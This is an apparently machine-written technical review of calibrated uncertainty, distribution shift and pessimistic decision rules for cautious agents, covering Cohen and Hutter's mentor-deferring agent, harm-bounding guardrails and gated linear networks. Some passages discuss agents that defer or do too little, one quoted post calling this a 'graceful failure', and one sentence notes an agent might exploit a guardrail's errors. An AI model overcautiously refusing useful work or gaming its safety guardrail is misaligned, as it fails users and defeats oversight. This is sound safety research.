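# Calibrated uncertainty in neural networks for cautious decision-making agents

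## Calibration, ignorance and distribution shift

Uncertainty estimation methods predict how likely a neural network's output is to be wrong. Engineers use these estimates to decide when a system should hand a case to a person, or how far to trust a prediction about an untried action. The estimates matter most for a cautious agent, a program that chooses actions and avoids or defers those whose consequences it cannot predict. The agent's safety depends on how well it estimates its own uncertainty, because if the estimate is too low, the agent will go ahead when it should stop.

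Ordinary training does not provide this estimate. It adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs match the labels on recorded examples. In the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) attributes most cases of unreliable confidence scores to this procedure, which is designed for accuracy and does not ensure that the scores are reliable.

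### From an input to a probability

Take a network that reads chest X-rays and chooses between pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy. The pixel values pass through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. The large shared part of the network, the backbone, turns the image into features, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A final layer combines the features into one score per answer, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into shares:

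p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax converts logits of 4, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. When the target is a quantity, such as the payoff of an action, the network outputs either a single estimate or the mean and variance of a normal distribution.

The three shares are positive and sum to one, as probabilities must, but that alone does not make them trustworthy. Halving all three logits changes the shares to 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%. Doing this for every image would leave every top answer unchanged, so measuring accuracy can't show which shares are more trustworthy. Training tends to produce the more extreme ones, because its labels put the whole probability on a single answer and the usual loss function keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the network classifies the training images correctly. The softmax also has no share for "none of these", so even for a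 photograph of a bicycle it divides 100% among pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy.

### Calibration and its measures

A neural network is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a network classifies X-rays at the hospital that supplied its training images, and gives its top answer a probability of 90% on 1,000 of them. If 900 of those answers are right, the network is calibrated at that level. A second hospital, with a different scanner, then installs the same network, and only 700 of 1,000 answers given at 90% are right. The network is now overconfident by 20 percentage points, but users can't tell from the stated probability, which is 90% at both hospitals.

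Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe calibration by comparing the real world with one in which outcomes follow the predicted probabilities. Calibration error measures how easily a statistical test can distinguish the two. In the second hospital, a tally of right and wrong answers is enough to tell them apart.

The commonest such tally is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number n_b of predictions in it:

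ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The example has one bin, with an ECE of 0 in the first hospital and 0.20 in the second. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that ECE depends on the choice of bins and that overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

Log loss needs no bins. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If we score each forecast on whether the answer is right, the 90% forecasts have a log loss of 0.325 in the first hospital and 0.765 in the second. A flat forecast of 70% would have scored 0.611 in the second hospital, so 0.154 of the loss there comes from miscalibration. The remaining 0.611 is there because even a calibrated forecast of 70% leaves the outcome uncertain. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster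 gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Accuracy lacks this property because it ignores everything except the top answer.

Calibration for predicted quantities is measured by interval coverage, the share of cases in which the predicted interval contains the true outcome. Suppose a network predicts a hospital stay of 6 days with a standard deviation of 2 days. Assuming a normal distribution, the 90% interval runs from about 2.7 to 9.3 days. If the network is calibrated, about 90% of such intervals over many patients should contain the actual length of stay.

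All of these properties describe a collection of predictions, and none can certify a single prediction. A model can also achieve them in ways that don't help an agent decide which cases to defer. As Valdenegro-Toro points out, a classifier that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, and an infinitely wide interval always contains the true value.

### Ignorance and chance

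A confidence score of 90% does not show how much of the remaining 10% is aleatoric uncertainty and how much is epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, which more data could fix. The distinction matters because an agent can weigh a gamble with known odds but may do better to ask someone first when the odds are unknown.

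*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses coins to show that calibration cannot distinguish randomness from ignorance. A predictor may give heads 50% because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish two kinds of coin with opposite biases. If one kind lands heads nine times in ten, the other once in ten, and both are equally common, half of the tosses over many coins come up heads. The 50% forecast is then perfectly calibrated and has the same log loss as it would for fair coins.

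The standard way to divide the total, which Gillis and Trappenberg set out, needs several plausible predictors in place of one. It uses entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how spread out a probability distribution is. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate predictions, and the epistemic part is what remains, which grows as the predictors disagree. For the fair coin, every plausible predictor gives 50%, so the whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric. For the unidentified biased coin, the plausible predictions are 90% and 10%. Each has an entropy of 0.47 bits, their average still has 1 bit, and the epistemic part is 0.53 bits. One softmax output has no second prediction to disagree with, so it cannot yield this figure. (A joint prediction, a probability for several outcomes together, such as two tosses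 of the same coin, would also tell the cases apart.)

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the arithmetic suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that a coin toss counts as pure chance only until someone measures the coin's physical state. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, considers a learner left with two theories, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between theories, but low if it means the number of theories remaining.

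A sharper objection concerns the phrase "more data could remove". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two locations. Labels at the first are fair coin flips, while every label at the second equals the same hidden bit. All the training data comes from the first location, but the question is about the labels at the second. The uncertainty stays at one bit however much of this data is collected, yet a single observation at the second location removes it. If a small fraction η of the data came from the second location, the number of samples needed would grow as 1/η. So the definition holds only for data that bears on the question. An agent that avoids every action it is unsure of never collects such data, and its ignorance can last indefinitely unless someone else supplies the observation.

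### Calibration, ranking and detection

People often use "good uncertainty" for three abilities. One is calibration, and another is ranking, which means giving wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for a score that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

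The first hospital's example shows that a score can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. A score of 90% on all 1,000 X-rays has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5. A score of 99% on the 900 correct answers and 95% on the 100 wrong ones would have a poor ECE of about 0.10 but rank perfectly, so a rule that sends everything below 97% to a radiologist would catch every error. Rescaling a score without changing the order of the answers can fix calibration but can't improve ranking.

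The third ability is off-distribution detection, which means recognizing when an input is unlike the training data, whatever the answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is separate from a classifier's uncertainty, which is about which of the known labels to assign. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane shares the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Familiar images can also be hard to label. Some photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, show several objects and so have more than one right label. Uncertainty scores separated these from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of foreign ones.

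Feature distances also detected unfamiliar inputs poorly. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a feature-distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537, where chance is 0.5. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. This is an example of feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. It can undermine any method that estimates uncertainty from the backbone's features.

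For a cautious agent, an unfamiliar image does little harm if the network still classifies it correctly. The danger is a confident error, such as labeling an airplane a cat, and calibration on familiar data offers no protection against it.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it is applied to in use. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, classifies shifts by what changes. Here, x is the input and y is the outcome.

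In covariate shift, the inputs change while p(y|x) stays the same, as with the new scanner. The textbook describes a startup that developed a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and many other differences unrelated to the disease, so it would have been of little use with real patients.

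In label shift, the frequency of outcomes changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a pattern of symptoms is nine times as common among the sick as among the healthy. If half of all patients are sick, a patient with the pattern has a 90% chance of being sick. If one in ten is sick, the chance is 50%. A network calibrated on the first population would still predict 90% in the second.

Concept shift changes p(y|x) itself, as when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis. In an extreme case, the inputs keep their distribution while all the labels flip, so that every "cat" is now a "dog". Any uncertainty estimate computed from inputs alone stays the same, so no method can detect the change without new outcomes.

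Experiments confirm that calibration on familiar data is a poor guide to calibration after a shift. Valdenegro-Toro repeated a well-known 2019 test by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, in which test images are corrupted more and more severely, and ECE rose with the corruption for several kinds of uncertainty estimate. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer, heavily pretrained image classifiers such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on familiar images, with an ECE of 0.094. Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset this underconfidence and lowered the newer models' ECE by 0.022 to 0.037 on one set of newly collected images. That result is no reason to expect the same improvement under other shifts.

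Their results on recalibration are more troubling. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data, cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images to 0.016. But on severely corrupted images, it left another model, EVA, worse calibrated than no scaling did.

An agent can also cause the shift itself. In the textbook's example, a lender's model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants wear Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes this effect as a map D(θ) from a model's parameters θ to the distribution that follows its deployment. Retraining on the new data changes θ, which may shift the distribution again. The distribution can also shift without anyone reacting to the agent, because an agent that chooses different actions from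 those in its training data changes which cases it meets.

### Agents and the five methods

Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents learn from rewards, which are numbers that score the results of actions. A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or a probability for each action. A value estimate is a prediction of the total reward from an action and from whatever the policy does afterwards. In a contextual bandit, which *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) calls a "one-step sequential decision problem", the agent sees a situation, picks an action and receives a reward. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded experience, without new trials.

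In the offline setting, it is hard for an agent to avoid causing distribution shift through its own choices. If the doctors in the recorded data almost never gave a certain drug to children, a policy that prescribes it to them relies on a value estimate based on almost no data, and the agent needs an uncertainty estimate that reflects this.

Each unit in a gated linear network learns to predict the outcome directly and switches between sets of weights according to the input. These networks can provide a pseudocount, which estimates how often similar inputs have occurred before. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starting weights and use their disagreement as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian last layer keeps one backbone and puts a probability distribution over the final layer's weights. Epistemic neural networks take an extra random input, the epistemic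 index, and varying it gives different plausible predictions. Conformal methods use held-out cases to turn any trained network's output into a set or interval with guaranteed coverage. The guarantee requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

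## How an agent turns uncertainty into caution

An agent that can estimate its uncertainty still needs a decision rule that uses the estimate. The simplest rule, called greedy selection, is to take the action with the highest estimated value. This rule ignores uncertainty and tends to select actions whose values the agent has overestimated.

### The selection of overestimated actions

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 actions. Ninety are familiar, and each has a true value of 0 and an estimate whose error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten are unfamiliar, and each has a true value of −1 and an estimate whose error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Every estimate is correct on average, but a greedy agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The highest familiar estimate is typically about 0.25, and the highest unfamiliar one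 about 0.54. The agent therefore picks an unfamiliar action roughly two times in three, and loses 1 each time.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, put a limit on the damage. Write f(x) for the true value of an option x, f̂(x) for its estimate, x* for the best option and x̂ for the option with the highest estimate. Then

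f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min_x [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + max_x [f̂(x) − f(x)]

The first term is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate of any option, so one large overestimate can ruin the choice. In the example, the terms are typically −0.54 and 1.54, and their sum of 1 is exactly the greedy agent's loss. Buckman and colleagues expect losses on most real tasks to come close to their worst-case bound, because bad policies far outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them. *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems* studies a commercial recommender whose earlier choices skew the data it learns from, and uses Bayesian uncertainty estimates to make its next choices more conservative.

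### Decision rules

The most common remedy is the lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple κ of the estimated uncertainty σ from the estimated value Q̂:

LCB(a) = Q̂(a) − κ·σ(a)

With κ = 2 and the true errors, the best familiar action in the example scores about 0.05 and the best-looking unfamiliar one −1.46. The agent now picks an unfamiliar action only about 1% of the time. But if it estimates its error as 0.1 everywhere, it subtracts 0.2 from every estimate, the scores become 0.05 and 0.34, and it makes the same mistake as before. A uniform penalty of any size leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so the correction works only if σ is larger for less familiar actions.

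Caution can also make the agent reject good actions. If one of the unfamiliar actions were really worth 1, its average score would be −1, and the agent would pass it over about 85% of the time. Agents that can gather new data often add the uncertainty term instead of subtracting it, so that they try unfamiliar actions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes no sense in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent cannot collect the data that would correct an overestimate.

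Two rules from finance use the whole distribution of an action's payoff R. Value at risk, a criterion closely linked to conformal prediction sets, is the payoff that marks off the worst share α of cases. Conditional value at risk is the average payoff within that share:

VaR_α = the α-quantile of R

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u du

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 5% value at risk is μ − 1.64σ and the 5% conditional value at risk is μ − 2.06σ, so both rules reduce to lower confidence bounds. They differ sharply when disasters are rare. If an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 96% and −100 with probability 4%, its 5% value at risk is 1, because the disaster's probability is below 5%. Its conditional value at risk is about −80.

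A worst-case rule needs no standard deviation. It takes a set M of plausible models of the world and scores each action by the model that gives it the lowest value:

score(a) = min over m in M of V_m(a)

The agent's decision depends on the set of possibilities it considers, which may leave out the truth if it is small and may include a disastrous outcome for every action if it is very large.

The last rule is to ask for help. The agent acts if its best cautious score is above a threshold, and otherwise hands the decision to a person, called a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a distance test instead. The agent follows its own algorithm when the current state is close to states it has already asked about, and otherwise asks the mentor. The goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. Small risks compound because the chance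 of avoiding catastrophe over a lifetime is the product of the chances at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps.

Without a mentor, an agent can only abstain. Plaut (2025) studied this case in *Learning When Not to Learn*, for an agent whose baseline policy works well on familiar inputs. When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, cautious exploration can shrink the agent's average loss per step, relative to the best policy, towards zero. If every input is far from the familiar ones, the agent has no safe way to explore and this guarantee is impossible. Even with independent draws, the bound on the loss grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it means little for inputs such as images.

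### Dislike of risk and pessimism about the unknown

These formulas make an agent averse to risk when applied to the possible outcomes of an action, and pessimistic when applied to plausible estimates of the action's average value.

Suppose the fair coin and the unidentified biased coin from the previous section each pay 1 for heads and 0 for tails. On a single toss the two bets have the same payoff distribution, so value at risk and conditional value at risk rate them equally. The worst-case expected payoff over plausible models is 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.1 for the biased one. A few dozen tosses would show which way the biased coin leans and remove this pessimism, but risk aversion towards the fair coin would remain.

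An agent can also combine the two attitudes. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the quantiles of the total reward, which describe chance, and lowers each one by a penalty for ignorance. In theory, the penalty should shrink with 1/√N, where N is the number of times the data contain the given action in the given state, and should be larger for quantiles in regions where outcomes are sparse. The penalty's exact size depends on the unknown distribution of rewards, so the practical version multiplies an uncertainty estimate by a tuning constant.

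### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Designers can't list every disaster that a capable agent should avoid. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an idealized agent for this situation. The agent is pessimistic about the unknown, but it is neutral towards known risks because it judges a policy by its expected reward within each model.

The agent starts with a countable set of world-models. Each one predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At every step it ranks the models and keeps the most probable ones until they hold more than a share β of its belief. If β is 0.95 and the models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, it keeps the first three. It then follows the policy π with the best worst case:

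π_β = argmax_π min over ν in M_β of V_ν(π)

Here M_β is the set of world-models the agent kept, and V_ν(π) is the expected reward of policy π in world-model ν, with later rewards counting for less.

An agent like this avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent also keeps a set of models of how the mentor behaves. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would collect. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

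Cohen and Hutter proved that the value of the agent's policy eventually reaches at least that of the mentor's, and that the chance of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety theorem is about an event E that has not yet happened. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world-model μ. The constant c_E comes from the proof, which imagines a harsh twin of the true model. The twin makes identical predictions until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin stays c_E times as probable as the truth. While the twin is among the models the agent kept, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either finds a better plan or defers. Nobody has to define E. The designers need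 only an upper limit on the amount of computation it takes to recognize it.

The assumptions are strong. The true world must be in the agent's set of models, and the mentor's policy in the set of mentor-models. The set must contain the harsh twins, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every model up to some level of computational complexity. Observed rewards must stay above a small positive minimum, though this matters only for performance. The theorem also allows the mentor to cause E, so safety depends on a mentor who won't. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there, and the agent is far too expensive to compute except with very simple sets of models. (Code for practical pessimistic agents exists, built on gated linear networks.)

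The agent can improve on its mentor's choices. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, and the agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time.

### The objection that the agent may always defer

The safety bound can require a β very close to 1. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1% and its harsh twin is a thousandth as probable. Guaranteeing safety with 99% probability then requires 1 − β to be at most one in ten million. The agent would have to consider many far-fetched models, some of which would predict disaster from almost any action.

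In a forum post with the same title as the paper, michaelcohen (2020) conceded that he did not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, worried that an agent with a safe β might end up always deferring to its mentor.

In principle, the theorem rules this out, since the chance of deferring eventually falls to zero for any β below 1, but that could take longer than anyone is willing to wait. Cohen and Hutter point out that if the mentor acts alone for a while first, the true model gains probability, and the bound holds with a less extreme β. They also argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent can still exploit any pattern that the evidence makes 99% certain, and that people overlook many such patterns.

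*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post, replaces the list of models with an adversary, a learned world-model in which the agent trains. The adversary is trained to predict low rewards while still fitting the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best model. Suppose that every lie in the training data led to a low reward. The most probable model may be one in which only lies people can detect are punished. A model in which every lie is punished also fits the data, so the adversary can predict low rewards for all lies, and the agent learns not to lie at all. New actions also become less of a problem, because the agent can try them in the simulated world first.

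The post responds to the deferral objection by proposing narrower pessimism. More data about harmless actions would force the adversary to accept them, and designers could make the agent pessimistic about a few questions, such as whether it is lying, and neutral about the rest. If the agent still does too little, the post calls that a graceful failure. This is reasonable where inaction does little harm, but it would not satisfy a hospital that needs a decision. The safety argument also assumes that training finds the harshest plausible model. If training settles on a milder one, the agent will be overconfident, and the post reports no experiment measuring how often that happens.

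Pessimism can also apply to imitation. Developers often penalize a trained agent for moving too far, by a statistical measure of distance, from a base policy that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an optimizer can exploit strange actions that an ordinary Bayesian imitator is not confident enough to exclude. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. The paper describes this as replacing "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" with "Don't do anything I might never do". It acknowledges that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

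### Bounding the probability of harm

A related proposal, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), leaves the agent unchanged and adds a guardrail that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee whose members hold different theories, all consistent with the data, one of which is correct. The highest estimate on the committee can't be lower than the correct member's, whereas the average can be too low if that member is in the minority.

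To stop absurd theories from dominating, the guardrail accounts for each theory's probability given the data. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, it uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm, though the result does not establish how much data is needed.

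An agent's choices change what it observes, so Bengio and colleagues also proved a version for dependent data. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm among the kept theories is at least the true probability of harm at every step.

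One experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated choice among ten actions whose average rewards depended on a hidden string of ten bits. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. There are 1,024 possible strings with equal prior probability, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. With α that close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail that averaged over the theories.

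Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities let many agents die when it allowed up to a 10% risk per action, because a 10% risk repeated 25 times compounds to a 93% risk overall.

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, this guardrail needs no mentor, but it needs data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing that data to future work. They list overcaution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as one possible remedy. Another open problem is that a neural network would have to approximate the probabilities, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

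### What offline reinforcement learning requires of an estimate

All of these designs depend on good uncertainty estimates. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) says that both the pessimistic agent and the pessimistic imitator need more efficient ways to compute them. Cohen worked on Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to past cases and give an uncertainty with every prediction. The standard method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points. Cohen's version takes time only slightly more than proportional to the number of data points, and it predicted better than other fast approximations on regression benchmarks.

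Offline reinforcement learning has a precise statement of what "good" means. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed an algorithm that works backwards from the last step of a task. At each step h it estimates the value of action a in state s as the immediate reward plus the value of what follows, and subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a). The penalty is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the collection of the data,

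|estimated value − correct value| ≤ Γ_h(s, a) for all s, a and h at once

where the correct value is what the same calculation would give with the true rewards and transitions. If this holds, the agent's expected loss compared with the optimal policy is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. Gaps in the data about bad actions then cost nothing.

This condition is much stricter than calibration. In the example with 100 actions, an interval of two standard deviations contains the true value about 95% of the time for each action, but all 100 intervals contain their true values at once only about 1% of the time. Raising that 1% to 95% requires a multiplier of about 3.5 instead of 2. The smaller penalty happened to correct the choice in that example, but it would not satisfy the theorem with a small ξ.

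A penalty can also meet the condition but be too large to be useful. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts each further step by a factor γ, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, so a penalty of 100 everywhere is always valid. Buckman and colleagues showed that methods which keep a policy close to the one that collected the data are in effect using this trivial estimate, and that such methods may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. They wrote in 2020 that this estimate was the only uncertainty function anyone could implement for neural networks. In Freeway, one of the small video games they tested, a method of this kind barely improved on imitation, although an agent with no pessimism did nearly as well as possible on some of the same datasets.

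Jin and colleagues had a better penalty for a simpler class of problems, in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features φ:

Γ(s, a) = β·√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

In this formula, β is a scaling constant, and the matrix Λ records which combinations of features the data contain. If every action has its own feature, the penalty becomes β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the action appears in the data. The proof assumes features that are fixed in advance, but a neural network learns its features from the data.

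Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) combines a small ensemble with Bayesian last layers and shows that the resulting uncertainty matches Jin and colleagues' penalty, again under the linear assumptions. Its practical algorithm approximates the Bayesian calculation, which is infeasible to do exactly at scale. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) avoids the penalty by taking the worst case over all value functions in a chosen class that fit the data. Its guarantee needs good data about only one good policy, but the class has to be rich enough to represent that policy's values and the intermediate steps in computing them.

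*Generalization in offline RL* (2026) gives a guarantee for a neural network trained on pessimistic values. With high probability, the network chooses optimal actions in new situations if the gap in value between optimal and other actions is large enough. The pessimism can be arbitrarily strong as long as it preserves this gap. But the required gap depends on the network's architecture, the dataset and the true optimal values, and an agent that knew those values could already choose optimal actions without the guarantee.

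None of these results shows that the uncertainty estimate of an ordinary network, which learns its own features, is a ξ-uncertainty quantifier. Practical algorithms subtract an estimate anyway. *UNIQ* (2026) uses the disagreement among an ensemble's value estimates and adjusts the degree of caution with conformal calibration. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its standard deviation from the two value networks that existing algorithms already keep, which saves computation but bases the penalty on the gap between only two estimates.

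## Gated linear networks: counting how often similar inputs have been seen

The simplest sign that an agent knows an action well is the number of times it has tried it. But a network with dozens of numerical inputs rarely receives exactly the same combination of values twice, so an exact count would be zero for almost every new case. Gated linear networks instead provide a pseudocount, which estimates how often similar inputs have been seen. Calculating it adds almost no computation, because these networks already sort inputs into regions to make their predictions.

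Gated linear networks come from data compression, where a program predicts each bit of a file and learns from it before predicting the next. In *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks*, Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2017) showed that the networks inside PAQ, a family of compression programs, are a special case of a broader design. They also proved that a large enough network of this kind will learn any continuous density function on a bounded region.

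### One neuron

Every neuron in a gated linear network outputs a probability for the event that the whole network predicts, such as a treatment working, whereas a hidden neuron's output in an ordinary network has no fixed meaning. Each neuron receives a list of probabilities p₁, …, p_d for the same event from the layer below, along with side information z, which is usually the original input features. The neuron uses z only to choose its weights.

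Half-spaces determine which weights a neuron uses for a given input. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, that is, all points z for which v·z ≥ b. If z consists of a patient's age and blood pressure, the boundary is a straight line. In *Gated Linear Networks* (2019), Veness, Lattimore and colleagues draw the direction v and the offset b at random before training and never change them. (*Explicitising The Implicit Intrepretability of Deep Neural Networks Via Duality* (2022) describes a related network that learns its gates instead.) A neuron with four half-spaces sorts inputs into up to 16 regions, one for each pattern of sides. It keeps a separate list of weights for each region and uses the list for the region that contains the input.

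The neuron then combines its input probabilities by geometric mixing:

p = σ(Σ_i w_i · logit(p_i))

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is its inverse. Suppose two neurons below give the treatment chances of 80% and 60%, and both active weights are 0.5. The logits are 1.39 and 0.41, their weighted sum is 0.90, and the mixture is 71%. A weight of zero would make the neuron ignore that forecast, and a negative weight would reverse it. With a positive weight, a forecast very close to zero pulls the whole mixture towards zero, which Veness and colleagues describe as a right of veto.

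When the outcome y arrives (1 if the treatment worked, 0 if not), the neuron adjusts its active weights:

w_i ← w_i − η · (p − y) · logit(p_i)

Here η is the learning rate. If the treatment worked and η is 0.1, the weights rise to 0.540 and 0.512, and the same forecasts then produce 72.2%. The weights for the other regions don't change. The neuron also clips its weights to a fixed range so that they can't grow without limit.

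This update follows the slope of the neuron's log loss, which is convex in the active weights. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution, and the starting weights matter little. With a suitable schedule of learning rates, the neuron's total loss after T examples exceeds that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows only in proportion to √T.

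### Layers without backpropagation

The first layer takes the input features, squeezed into the range between 0 and 1, as its initial "forecasts". Each later layer mixes the forecasts of the layer below, and a single neuron at the top gives the network's answer. Because each layer begins with a logit and ends with its inverse, the two cancel between layers, and the whole network reduces to

p = σ(W_L(z) ⋯ W₂(z) · W₁(z) · logit(p₀))

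where p₀ is the list of initial forecasts and each matrix W_i(z) holds the active weights of layer i. Within any one region, then, the network is linear. Without the half-spaces, the product would collapse into a single matrix, and many layers could do no more than one neuron.

Most networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the final answer to find how much each hidden weight contributed. A gated linear network doesn't need this step because every neuron predicts the outcome, so each one can calculate its own error and adjust its own weights as soon as the outcome is known. The network can therefore learn from each example in a single forward pass, without storing it.

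In exchange, Veness and colleagues gave up learned features. The hidden layers of an ordinary image network may learn to respond to edges or shapes, but those of a gated linear network only refine forecasts, using boundaries chosen at random before training.

An update changes the network's predictions most for inputs that fall in the same region as the training example for every neuron, and less for inputs that share fewer half-spaces with it. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks* (2022) illustrates this with two first-layer neurons whose boundaries cut a plane into quadrants. The top-right and bottom-right quadrants lie on the same side of one boundary, so inputs from either quadrant use and update the same weights in that neuron. This sharing suggests measuring familiarity by counting how often each list of active weights has been updated.

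### From regions to a pseudocount

In *Online Learning in Contextual Bandits using Gated Linear Networks*, Sezener, Hutter and colleagues (2020) used this idea to build an agent for contextual bandits. The agent keeps one network for each action, and all the networks use the same half-spaces. It keeps a counter for every combination of neuron, region and action. When it takes action a, it adds 1 to the counter for a in each neuron's active region.

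One way to combine the counters would be to count only past inputs that fell in the same region for every neuron at once. But a network in their experiments has 111 neurons with eight half-spaces each, or 888 boundaries, so few inputs would match on all of them. The agent instead looks up a separate count N_u for each neuron u and combines the counts with a soft minimum, a weighted average that favours the smallest values:

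N̂ = Σ_u ω_u N_u / Σ_u ω_u, with ω_u = (t − 1)^(−N_u / N_max)

In this formula, t is the current time step and N_max is the largest count. A neuron with a count of zero gets a weight of 1, and the neuron with the largest count gets a weight of 1/(t − 1).

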